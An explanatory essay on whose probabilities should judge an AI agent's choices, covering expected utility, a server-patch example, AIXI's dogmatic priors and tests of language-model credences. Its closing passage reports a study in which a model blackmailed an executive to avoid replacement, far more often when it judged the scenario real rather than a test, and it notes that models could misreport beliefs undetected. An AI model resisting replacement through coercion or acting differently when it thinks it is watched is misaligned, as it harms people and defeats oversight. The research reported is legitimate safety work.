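# Whose Probabilities Should Judge an AI Agent's Decisions Under Uncertainty

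## The question, and one decision judged five ways

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as answering a customer, moving money or changing the settings on a server. It usually acts without knowing all the facts, so to judge its choice we need to know how likely each possible result was when it acted, as well as what it did and what it was meant to achieve. There are usually several sources for those probabilities. The agent had its own beliefs, which may not have matched the evidence it had. The company that built the agent may believe something else, and there are also the actual frequencies of the results, which perhaps nobody knows. The choice of probabilities can change whether the same act is judged right or wrong.

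Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, does not settle which probabilities to use. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the mathematics allows more than one reading of "probability". Theorists often mean the chooser's degrees of belief, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, used objective chances. A third option is the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside whether the agent's beliefs were reasonable. People making their own choices can easily overlook the question of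 which probabilities to use, because they already have their own beliefs, but anyone judging a choice made by another person or a machine has to answer it.

### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. A person who is 80 per cent confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

An agent's prior is its credence before it takes an observation into account, and its posterior is its credence afterwards. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses one toss of a fair die to show how widely credences can differ. Alice sees a six, tells Bob only that the number is even, and tells Chris nothing. Chris gives a six a probability of 1/6, Bob gives it 1/3 and Alice gives it 1. Bob's figure follows from Bayes' rule,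 the standard formula for updating, which a later edition of the book sets out under the heading *Probability*. He multiplies his prior for a six (1/6) by the probability of an even number if the die shows a six (1), then divides by the overall probability of an even number (1/2). None of the three has made a mistake, and their probabilities differ because they have different information about the die.

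Agents can also differ because one has updated badly or used a wrong picture of the world. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on the beliefs of language models, uses P_S(θ | x) for the posterior that an agent forms about an unknown fact θ after observing x. It distinguishes this from the correct posterior, P*(θ | x), and allows that the agent's posterior may be misspecified, meaning that it rests on a model that leaves out or misdescribes how the world works.

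Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mushroom that may be a paddy straw, which is edible, or a death cap. A good meal has a utility of +1, going hungry −1 and death −100. If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is safe, the expected utility of eating it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. The expected utility of leaving it is −1, so the agent should leave it, even though it is probably safe.

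The agent need not have done this sum. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains in a later chapter that the rule covers which act to choose but not the mental steps that lead to the choice, so an agent may follow it by habit or instinct. An evaluator, meaning whoever judges the agent, can therefore ask whether an act had the highest expected utility without finding a calculation inside the agent, which is useful when the agent is software whose inner workings are hard to read.

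Last, a policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible sequence of observations. "Bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy. *Sequential Decisions*, from the same AI textbook as the die example, counts eight policies for an agent that hears one of three forecasts and then either takes the umbrella or leaves it behind.

### One patch, five verdicts

Suppose that an agent maintains a company's servers. A software patch arrives, and the agent can install it now or wait for a human to check it. Installing is worth +10 if the patch is sound, because the servers get the fix early, and −90 if it is faulty, because they go down. Waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that the patch is faulty, the expected utility of installing is

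10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p.

That is positive only when p, the chance of a fault, is below 0.1. At 0.1 the two acts are equally good, and above 0.1 the agent should wait.

The agent's credence that the patch was faulty was 0.02. At that credence, installing the patch was worth +8, so the agent installed it. The logs it had access to supported a credence of 0.12, at which installing was worth −2. Its designer, the organisation that built it and decided to deploy it, had a credence of 0.15. The true fault rate for patches of this kind was 0.05, and this patch turned out to be faulty.

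| Basis for the verdict | Probability of a fault | Value of installing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own credence | 0.02 | +8 | Install |
| What the evidence supported | 0.12 | −2 | Wait |
| The designer's credence | 0.15 | −5 | Wait |
| The true fault rate | 0.05 | +5 | Install |
| What in fact happened | The patch was faulty | −90 | Wait |

The last two rows are both about the facts, but they conflict. Out of a hundred patches like this one, about ninety-five are sound and gain a total of 950, while five are faulty and lose a total of 450. An agent that installs all of them gains a net 500, an average of +5 per patch, but this patch was one of the faulty ones.

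The agent chose the same act that the true rate supports, but that doesn't mean it understood the risk. Its credence of 0.02 was lower than both the true rate and the rate its own logs supported. It led to the same act because it and the true rate are both below 0.1. The designer put the risk at three times the true rate.

The agent, the designer and an outside auditor may all accept the same payoffs of +10, −90 and 0 and still reach different verdicts, because they use different values of p. The agent here cares about outages exactly as much as the designer does, but it installed the patch because it thought an outage was very unlikely. The designer, who puts the chance of a fault at 15 per cent, may conclude instead that the agent doesn't care enough about outages. That would also explain the decision, since an agent that shared the designer's 0.15 but counted an outage as only −50 would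 install the patch too (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = +1).

The utilities determine whether the difference in probabilities matters. The break-even point is the possible gain divided by the gain plus the possible loss, here 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1. If the loss from a faulty patch were only 40, the break-even point would rise to 0.2, and installing would be the better choice under all four probabilities in the table. If the loss were 990, the break-even point would fall to 0.01, and waiting would be better under all four. The standards conflict over this patch because some of their probabilities are below 0.1 and others are above it.

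So the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. It gives two sets of utilities, both of which rank being dry and unencumbered first, dry with an umbrella second and wet last. With one set, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. With the other, leaving it at home does, 4.4 against 4. But multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which option is better, so the patch could be worth +10,000 and −90,000 and the verdicts would be the same.

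An evaluator can sometimes avoid the question by using a rule that needs no probabilities. If one act gives a better result than the other whatever the facts turn out to be, it is the right choice on any probabilities. This doesn't settle the patch decision, because installing is better if the patch is sound and waiting is better if it isn't. Another such rule is to pick the act whose worst possible result is least bad. An agent that followed it would wait for the human check every time, even if only one patch in a billion were faulty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects worst-case reasoning with the example of a hundred sheep that will die of bad water unless their owner gives them an antidote. Even with the antidote, one sheep in a thousand dies. The worst case is therefore a hundred dead sheep either way, so an owner who followed this rule wouldn't buy the antidote.

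The opposite shortcut, acting on whatever is most likely, also fails. The patch is at least 85 per cent likely to be sound under each of the four probabilities, so an agent following this rule would install it in every case, however bad an outage might be. *Reasoning with Uncertainty* gives the example of a driver who assumes there won't be an accident and so never wears a seat belt.

### Choices, policies and the way the agent was made

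So far we have judged a single choice. An evaluator might be more interested in the policy behind it, which can be good even when the result is bad, or bad even though the choice was sensible.

To see how, take an evaluator who believes that half of all patches arrive with a clean log and a fault probability of 0.04, and the other half with a warning in the log and a fault probability of 0.24. (These numbers are only for this illustration.) Installing a patch with a clean log is then worth +6, and installing one with a warning is worth −14. An agent that can tell the two apart has four policies open to it:

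- always install, worth −4 per patch on average;
- always wait, worth 0;
- install only if the log is clean, worth +3;
- install only if there is a warning, worth −7.

The best policy is to install only when the log is clean, and it will still bring the servers down once in every twenty-five installations. The careless policy of always installing also installs when the log is clean, so someone who watched the agent handle one clean patch could not tell the two policies apart. *Sequential Decisions* calculates a policy's expected utility by taking each course of events possible under the policy, multiplying its utility by its probability, and adding the results. Judging a policy therefore also requires the evaluator to get probabilities from somewhere.

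Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, evaluate the process that produced the agent, which includes the designer's choice of data, goals and training method. In their model, a designer builds an agent and decides whether to deploy it. The designer is unsure how the environment works and how to specify its own preferences. The agent's policy is also uncertain, because it depends on how much the designer manages to build into the agent. Performance is an average over all these uncertainties, taken before the designer has worked out the details, and it "pertains to the agent design process rather than the realized agent policy". They argue that the probabilities in this average should be the designer's, not the agent's.

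In the patch example, suppose a training method yields the selective agent nine times out of ten and the careless one otherwise. The method's expected value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−4) = +2.3 per patch, which is better than having humans check everything. The method may still have produced the careless agent this time, and that agent may have made the right choice about this morning's patch.

### What the verdict is for

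People judge decisions for different reasons, and the reason affects what they need from a verdict.

One purpose is to guide the next choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* opens with ten miners trapped together in one of two flooding shafts. The rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Given the facts, the best act is certainly to block the shaft the miners are in, but the rescuer doesn't know which that is. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either means five deaths on average, and blocking neither means one. A rescuer who wants to minimize average deaths should therefore block neither, even though that is certain not to be the best act given the facts. An agent is in the same position. *Planning with Uncertainty*, another chapter of the AI textbook, notes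 that an agent can rely only on what it remembers and observes. The advice "install the patch if it is sound" is correct, but an agent can't use it without knowing whether the patch is sound.

People assign blame after the fact. The same decision theory textbook describes a doctor who recommends a smallpox vaccination for an infant during an outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million. The infant dies. The reader's task is to explain how the recommendation was wrong in one sense and right in another, and a parent and a medical board might well choose different senses. With a software agent, people must also decide who should bear the blame. It could be the designer, or the operator who let the agent install patches unsupervised.

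Whether to deploy the agent depends on how it will handle all the patches it meets, most of which nobody has seen yet. One outage is weak evidence about that. The designer has to compare the agent's expected record with what would happen without it, which Marklund and colleagues call the baseline value. Here the baseline value is 0, the value of sending every patch to a human.

In training, the verdict becomes a score that changes the agent's behaviour. A developer could score the installation at −90 for what happened, or at −5 using the designer's credence, and either score would push the agent towards waiting. A score of +5, from the true fault rate, would push it towards installing. If the developer scores only outcomes, the average over many installations will come to +5 when one training patch in twenty is faulty. If the developer has filled the training set with difficult cases, so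 that one patch in five is faulty, the average drops to −10 and the agent learns to wait.

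## Judging by the agent's own credences

Judged by its own credences, the patch agent chose rationally when it installed the patch, regardless of which credences its logs supported or what the patch then did to the servers. Many decision theorists use "rational" in this sense.

### Consistent preferences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) that the strength of a belief shows in how far a person would act on it. He argued that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, she behaves as if she had a credence in each claim and a utility for each outcome, and always took the gamble with the higher expected utility. (Recovering those numbers from real behaviour is a separate problem.)

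Leonard Savage, a statistician, worked this out in full in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an act as a list of its consequences in each possible state of the world, and he set out seven conditions on preferences among acts. Under the best known, the sure-thing principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage proved that preferences meeting all seven conditions fit exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale. On this view, a choice is rational if it maximizes expected utility as calculated from those two functions.

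Judging an agent by its own credences can expose inconsistent choices. Suppose a sound patch would bring a gain of 10. The agent installs it when a fault would cause a loss of 90 but, on the same information, declines when the loss would be only 40. Installing makes sense in the first case only if the agent's credence in a fault is at most 0.1, and declining makes sense in the second only if it is at least 0.2, so no single credence justifies both choices.

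A single choice is much harder to fault, because Savage's conditions don't limit the agent to credences that its evidence supports. He accepted this, and wrote that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence about the same claim. Ramsey wanted more than consistency. He thought that if a man concludes from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, his best credence would be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. But that standard depends on true frequencies, and subjective expected utility doesn't include it.

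### Rational, but not omniscient

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* brought a similar idea into AI. Their rational agent chooses the action that it can expect to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its builders gave it.

Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience, which would mean knowing how each action will turn out. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the street and, since there is no traffic, starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner crushes him, but he wasn't irrational to cross. Russell and Norvig don't excuse every kind of ignorance, though. A man who crosses a busy road without looking is irrational even if he gets across, because looking first has the higher expected performance.

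Russell and Norvig's definition refers to the agent's evidence and built-in knowledge, which can support different probabilities from the agent's credences. The two match if the agent starts from its built-in knowledge and updates correctly. The patch agent had a credence of 0.02, but its logs supported 0.12. It was right to install by its own credences, but on their definition it should have waited, unless something in its built-in knowledge justified the lower figure.

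### Why use the agent's own credences?

The main argument for the standard is that an agent, like the rescuer in the miners case, can act only on what it believes. Telling it to follow the evidence doesn't avoid this, because it would still have to act on its beliefs about what the evidence supports.

The standard also separates bad motives from factual mistakes. The patch agent underestimated the risk of an outage, while the agent that counted an outage as only −50 cared less about outages. If the designer convinces both that the chance of a fault is 0.15, the patch agent will wait, but the other will still install the patch. The designer needs to know which problem an agent has, because better fault data will correct only the mistaken belief.

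AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 post "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" defines alignment by an AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. Under his definition, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which people now often call intent alignment. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator in fact prefers oranges.

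One objection is that good motives don't prevent disasters. Christiano's list of mistakes an aligned assistant might make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He answers that knowledge and competence are problems separate from alignment, and that calling an AI aligned doesn't mean it is safe in every respect. I think that is fair as a point about definitions. A defender might add that an agent that wants to help will also want to find its factual mistakes, so its beliefs should improve as it gathers evidence. But the agent uses its own credences to judge whether evidence is worth gathering, and it may conclude that it isn't.

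### AIXI, an agent with a prior over every computable world

The clearest demonstration uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. It doesn't know what sort of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one, ν, a positive prior weight w(ν), with larger weights for environments that shorter programs can describe. Its overall prediction is the weighted mixture

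ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards | actions).

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. It updates by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly, so it follows subjective expected utility exactly, with reward as its utility. No computer can run it, because neither the weights in ξ nor the best policy is computable.

A universal prior is one that gives positive weight to every environment in this class. There are many universal priors, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Formally, the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines as a machine that can emulate every other Turing machine when given a suitable prefix.

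The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Hutter hoped that the choice would matter similarly little for AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he contrasted AIXI with the subjective expected utility principle, which leaves the prior open, and called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". If he had been right, an agent's own credences would have been a much stricter standard, at least for an ideal agent.

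### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of prior can determine almost everything AIXI does.

1. Pick any policy π that a program can carry out. It can be as foolish as you like.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and then 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
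3. Pick a small number ε and form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment that had positive weight in ξ still has some, so the new prior is universal too. (The weights need not add up to 1. What matters is that ν has 1/ε times as much weight as ξ.)
4. Let the agent follow π and update on what it sees. Since ν and ξ make the same predictions along π, no observation favours either. The agent's credence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and its credence in ξ at ε/(1 + ε).
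5. Compare its options. If it stays with π, it expects whatever ξ predicts for π. If it leaves, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, which averages out at no more than ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that leaving π leads to hell, so it values leaving at 0.0099 at most. It stays with π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so, even if another policy would in fact earn close to 1.

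Theorem 7 of the paper generalizes the result. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ for which π's action is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with π and in which ξ gives π an expected value above ε. The condition on ε is needed because an agent whose prospects under π become bad enough has little to lose and may stop following π.

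If the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that it gives no weight to rewards after some step m, even that escape is unavailable. By Corollary 9, for any policy there is a universal mixture under which the policy's action is the only optimal one at every history it can reach up to step m. There are only finitely many such histories, because the sets of possible actions and observations are finite. The policy has a positive expected value at each of these histories, so one can choose ε below the smallest of those values. The policy need not be computable here, since only a finite table of its actions matters.

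Suppose the agent in the server example has a dogmatic prior for the policy "install every patch at once", again with ε = 0.01, and half of all patches are faulty. If the payoffs are rescaled so that an outage is worth 0, waiting 0.9 and a successful installation 1, installing earns 0.5 on average, while waiting would earn 0.9. The agent correctly learns from the outages that half its installations fail, but it keeps installing because it is almost certain that it would lose everything if it ever waited. Each of these choices is rational by its own credences. If it installs the patches because it believes the company would suffer far more otherwise, it is also aligned in Christiano's sense.

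The same problem affects attempts to rank agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as guaranteed to maximize expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, uses the same weighted average, so AIXI ranks first by definition if the score and the agent use the same prior. But Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under some universal prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

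### Could we constrain the prior?

Such a prior is hard to rule out on the grounds that nobody would build an agent with it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind it are unnatural, but they could find no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can emulate the other with a short translation program. The dogmatic machine can emulate the reference machine with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is about 7 when ε = 0.01. The length of the program for the other direction depends partly on how complicated π is, so a dogma about a simple policy like "install everything" adds little to it. Someone also has to choose the reference machine, which brings back the problem of deciding which machines are natural.

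Restricting the environments works better, because hell is possible only if some mistakes are permanent. Hutter had already proved that the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible performance if the agent considers only ergodic environments, where it can get from any state to any other, and plans over an ever-longer horizon. But such an agent gives no credence to irreversible mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that algorithms that assume ergodicity may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some mistakes are irreversible.

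Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it has, even a sensible one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains why. At some point the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring more isn't worth the reward it expects to lose, so it won't discover a better option that opens up later.

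An evaluator who rejects an agent's prior as unreasonable is judging the agent partly by the credences the evaluator thinks it should have had, not only by the credences it did have. On one view, evaluators should judge the prior too.

### Could we require its beliefs to converge on the truth?

The dogmatic agent already passes the most natural version of this test. As it follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. This is a theorem about all Bayesian agents whose priors give the true environment some weight. The server agent ends up right about its outages, but it stays wrong about what would happen if it waited, because it never waits.

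Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion for groups of agents that predict one another and themselves. They assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's hypotheses include the true one. Under this assumption, each agent's predictions about what it actually observes become accurate. But they also prove that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, each agent can hold beliefs under which its policy is the best response, and nothing that happens will contradict those beliefs. They attribute this to dogmatic beliefs and conclude that rational learning also needs robust exploration.

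In one of their examples, which involves no threat of hell, two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent gives some prior weight to the hypothesis that the other simply copies its current move. If that weight is above a certain threshold, both agents end up cooperating, each falsely believing that its own move causes the other's. Below the threshold, they end up defecting. The difference comes entirely from the prior, since the payoffs and the facts are the same in both cases.

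A stronger test is asymptotic optimality. An agent passes if the gap between the expected value of its own policy and that of the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, of the notions of optimality it considers, only this one is both objective and non-trivial in the general setting. Orseau's result means that AIXI fails the test. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to a wide range of utility functions, notes that objective guarantees are still hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in almost any environment.

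Passing wouldn't mean much by itself, though, because the test only compares the agent's performance with the best it could still do from its current situation. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent which destroys itself on the first step, and earns nothing afterwards, passes. All its remaining options are equally bad, so whichever it takes is optimal. An agent can also pass after any finite number of early mistakes, which could be all the mistakes a real agent has time to make.

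### Could we make it explore?

The dogmatic belief would be easy to refute. If the server agent waited once and then received any reward above zero, it could rule out ν. So the most direct remedy is to make the agent try things it doesn't think are worth trying.

Several methods do this. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture, without the added threat. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that such an agent becomes optimal in the limit, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero. Leike's thesis shows that if the agent can also recover from its mistakes, and the way it discounts the future meets some conditions, its average loss per step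 against the best policy goes to zero as well. A company can usually recover from a server outage, so exploration is a good answer for the patch agent.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends these guarantees to an agent that never builds a model of its environment. The agent predicts the return from each action directly and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at a small constant rate it picks one at random. Given a grain of truth, it eventually stays within any chosen margin of optimal performance, if the designer sets the exploration rate and a few other parameters to suit that margin. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires exploring on at most one step in a thousand. Deterministic policies, including AIXI's, can't give the same guarantee for margins below 0.25.

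But these agents are sometimes wrong by their own credences. AIXI's expected-utility calculation already includes the value of anything it might learn, and exploring still has lower expected utility than not exploring. An evaluator who requires exploration anyway is therefore overruling that calculation.

Sometimes the agent would be right to refuse to check a threat of hell, because an agent that has to check every such threat will eventually check a real one. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal (its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1), then any given event will either happen or become permanently out of its reach. Such an agent will therefore end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it could no longer bring about its own destruction.

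Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple test environment with permanent traps, it outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and its own fairly weak mentor. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so its value depends on the mentor knowing which risks are worth taking.

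## Finding out what a language-model agent believed

The example specified a credence of 0.02 for the patch agent, but a real agent doesn't come with such a number. Many agents now run on language models, and nobody can inspect a model and read off how likely it thought an outage was. An evaluator who wants to judge such an agent by its own credences has to infer them from its behaviour or ask for them.

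### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal credences

If the agent installs the patch, it presumably expected more from installing than from waiting, but many combinations of credence and values could explain that. Suppose success is worth 10, waiting is worth 0, a fault is a loss of L, and p is the agent's credence in a fault. Installing is then better whenever L is below 10(1 − p)/p. That limit is 490 at a credence of 0.02, 10 at 0.5, and about 1.1 at 0.9. So even an agent that was nearly sure of a fault would install the patch if it hardly minded outages.

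Watching more of an agent's choices rules out some combinations of probabilities and utilities, but it may never leave only one. An agent's choices depend only on the products of its probabilities and utilities. For the patch agent these are 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and 0.02 × (−90) = −1.8. A second agent gets the same two products if it has a credence of 0.15 that the patch is faulty and values success at about 11.5 and an outage at −12. If its utilities for all other acts differ from the first agent's in the same proportions, the two will always choose alike. They will still choose alike after new evidence, as long as they agree on how likely that evidence is if the patch is sound and how likely it is if the patch is faulty.

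Savage's theorem derives a single probability function from preferences because he assumed that a given consequence is worth the same in every state of the world. Researchers who study people make a similar assumption about money, and pay their subjects for accurate forecasts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that it is hard to justify any particular utility function for a language model, or to offer it a credible reward.

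The problem is worse if the agent's utilities may depend on what it has observed. We could then give an act a utility of 1 if the agent chose it after that observation, and 0 otherwise. Every choice would be optimal, whatever the agent believed about the patch. Even an agent that installed patches on Mondays and refused them on Tuesdays would be maximizing expected utility. The paper therefore allows utilities to depend only on the act and the true state. It also excludes utilities under which evidence never changes how the acts compare, since any behavior would be optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything.

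### Comparing what a model says with what it does

Asking the model for a probability is easier, but its answer, such as "30 per cent", may have nothing to do with how it chooses its actions. If a medical agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions, its developer will want to know whether it assigned too high a probability to its diagnosis or treated the questions as a burden. The agent's stated probability helps only if it describes what guided the decision.

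The paper proposes two tests. The first checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient's condition that the model used in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, 30 of them have it, and the model diagnoses it in 40. If the stated probability contained all of that information, about 12 of those 40 should be ill, the same 30 per cent as in the whole group. If 24 are ill, the model based its diagnoses partly on information that it left out of the stated probability.

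The second test checks whether the model shifts, as it should, towards acts that are relatively better if the patient is ill as the stated probability of disease rises. The model fails only if no utilities would make sense of its pattern of decisions, so the researchers don't need to know its actual utilities.

The paper proves that a "near-rational" agent that really held the stated credences could have produced the record of answers and decisions if and only if the record passes both tests. Such an agent tends to choose better acts but may choose partly at random.

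The researchers tried this on four diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a pediatrician had built for fever and crying. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The model gave a probability in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so that neither answer could influence the other.

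All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the other three set-ups, though the uncertainty range for the average reduction includes zero for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with decisions that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't change, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

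The paper concludes that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but the discrepancies were larger for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek. An evaluator would need to check the stated probabilities again for each new kind of task.

Doing well on these tests also didn't mean that a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. A model's overall estimate for a patient should equal the average of its estimates given each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. The models' overall estimates usually differed from that average by much more than a simple statistical predictor's did. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not reliably closer to it.

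Even passing both tests perfectly wouldn't show that the model holds the credences it states. A model that always stated half its real credence would pass both, because the stated figure would carry all the information in the real one and rise whenever it rose. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs without being caught.

### The point at which a model changes its decision

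One approach is to tell the model the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

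Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented the same decision in three ways, at four levels of risk. At one level, for example, the prompts said:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent;
- missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient;
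- a bet wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

For an agent that maximizes expected points, these are the same problem. The bet's expected value is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 10 per cent. At the other levels, the threshold is 5, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder don't treat any single answer as the model's credence. They infer a number z, between 0 and 1, that best accounts for all the answers the model gives about a case. For each kind of decision they then fit the formula

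logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)).

The model's switching point is the value of z at which it is as likely to act as not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, the switching point is about 0.1. A larger β makes the switch more abrupt.

For the most capable models, one number per case predicted most of what they did. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, or the other way round, they ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, which fits the earlier study's finding that strong models leave little out.

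The switching points showed a similar gap. Smolin and Wilder plotted them for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched close to the threshold in its instructions, no matter how the prompt described the problem. Qwen3 32B switched further from it, and the small Gemma 3 4B further still. The weaker models' switching points also changed with the wording, and these models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. A dislike of risk could explain this, so Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities that they can state and then apply a rule to.

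Comparing the wordings helps with the identification problem. The method fixes the scale of z by assuming that the model's stated probabilities equal z on average. If a model told to act at 10 per cent switches at 20, it could be stating twice its real credence or applying a higher threshold than instructed. Overstatement would move the switching point equally under all three wordings, so if the point is at 20 per cent for the bet and 10 per cent for the rule, the model must be treating the payoffs differently.

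A model's beliefs can change while it reasons, so an evaluator must also choose which credence to measure. For each of 30 cases per domain, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if a company asks a fresh copy of its patch agent how likely a fault was, the copy may answer 0.15 even though the run that installed the patch had reached 0.02. The company would do better to copy that run as it stood just before the installation and ask that copy. This also leaves the original run undisturbed, whereas asking a person about their beliefs can change what they do next.

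All these tests used single decisions about yes-or-no facts, so they don't show that one inferred credence would predict an agent's behaviour over hours of work.

### Agents that may think they are being tested

An agent can be unsure whether its situation is real. Developers test agents in invented companies and simulated networks, and an agent that suspects it is in such a test may act differently from one that doesn't.

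The AI company Anthropic looked at this in a June 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Its model Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional firm. The emails it read showed that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. In one version, the prompt instructed the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real in 107 (21.4 per cent), said it was an evaluation in 324 (64.8 per cent), and didn't commit to either in the other 69 (13.8 per cent). It blackmailed the executive in about 59 of the runs in which it had said the situation was real (55.1 per cent), and in about 21 of those in which it had said it was an evaluation (6.5 per cent).

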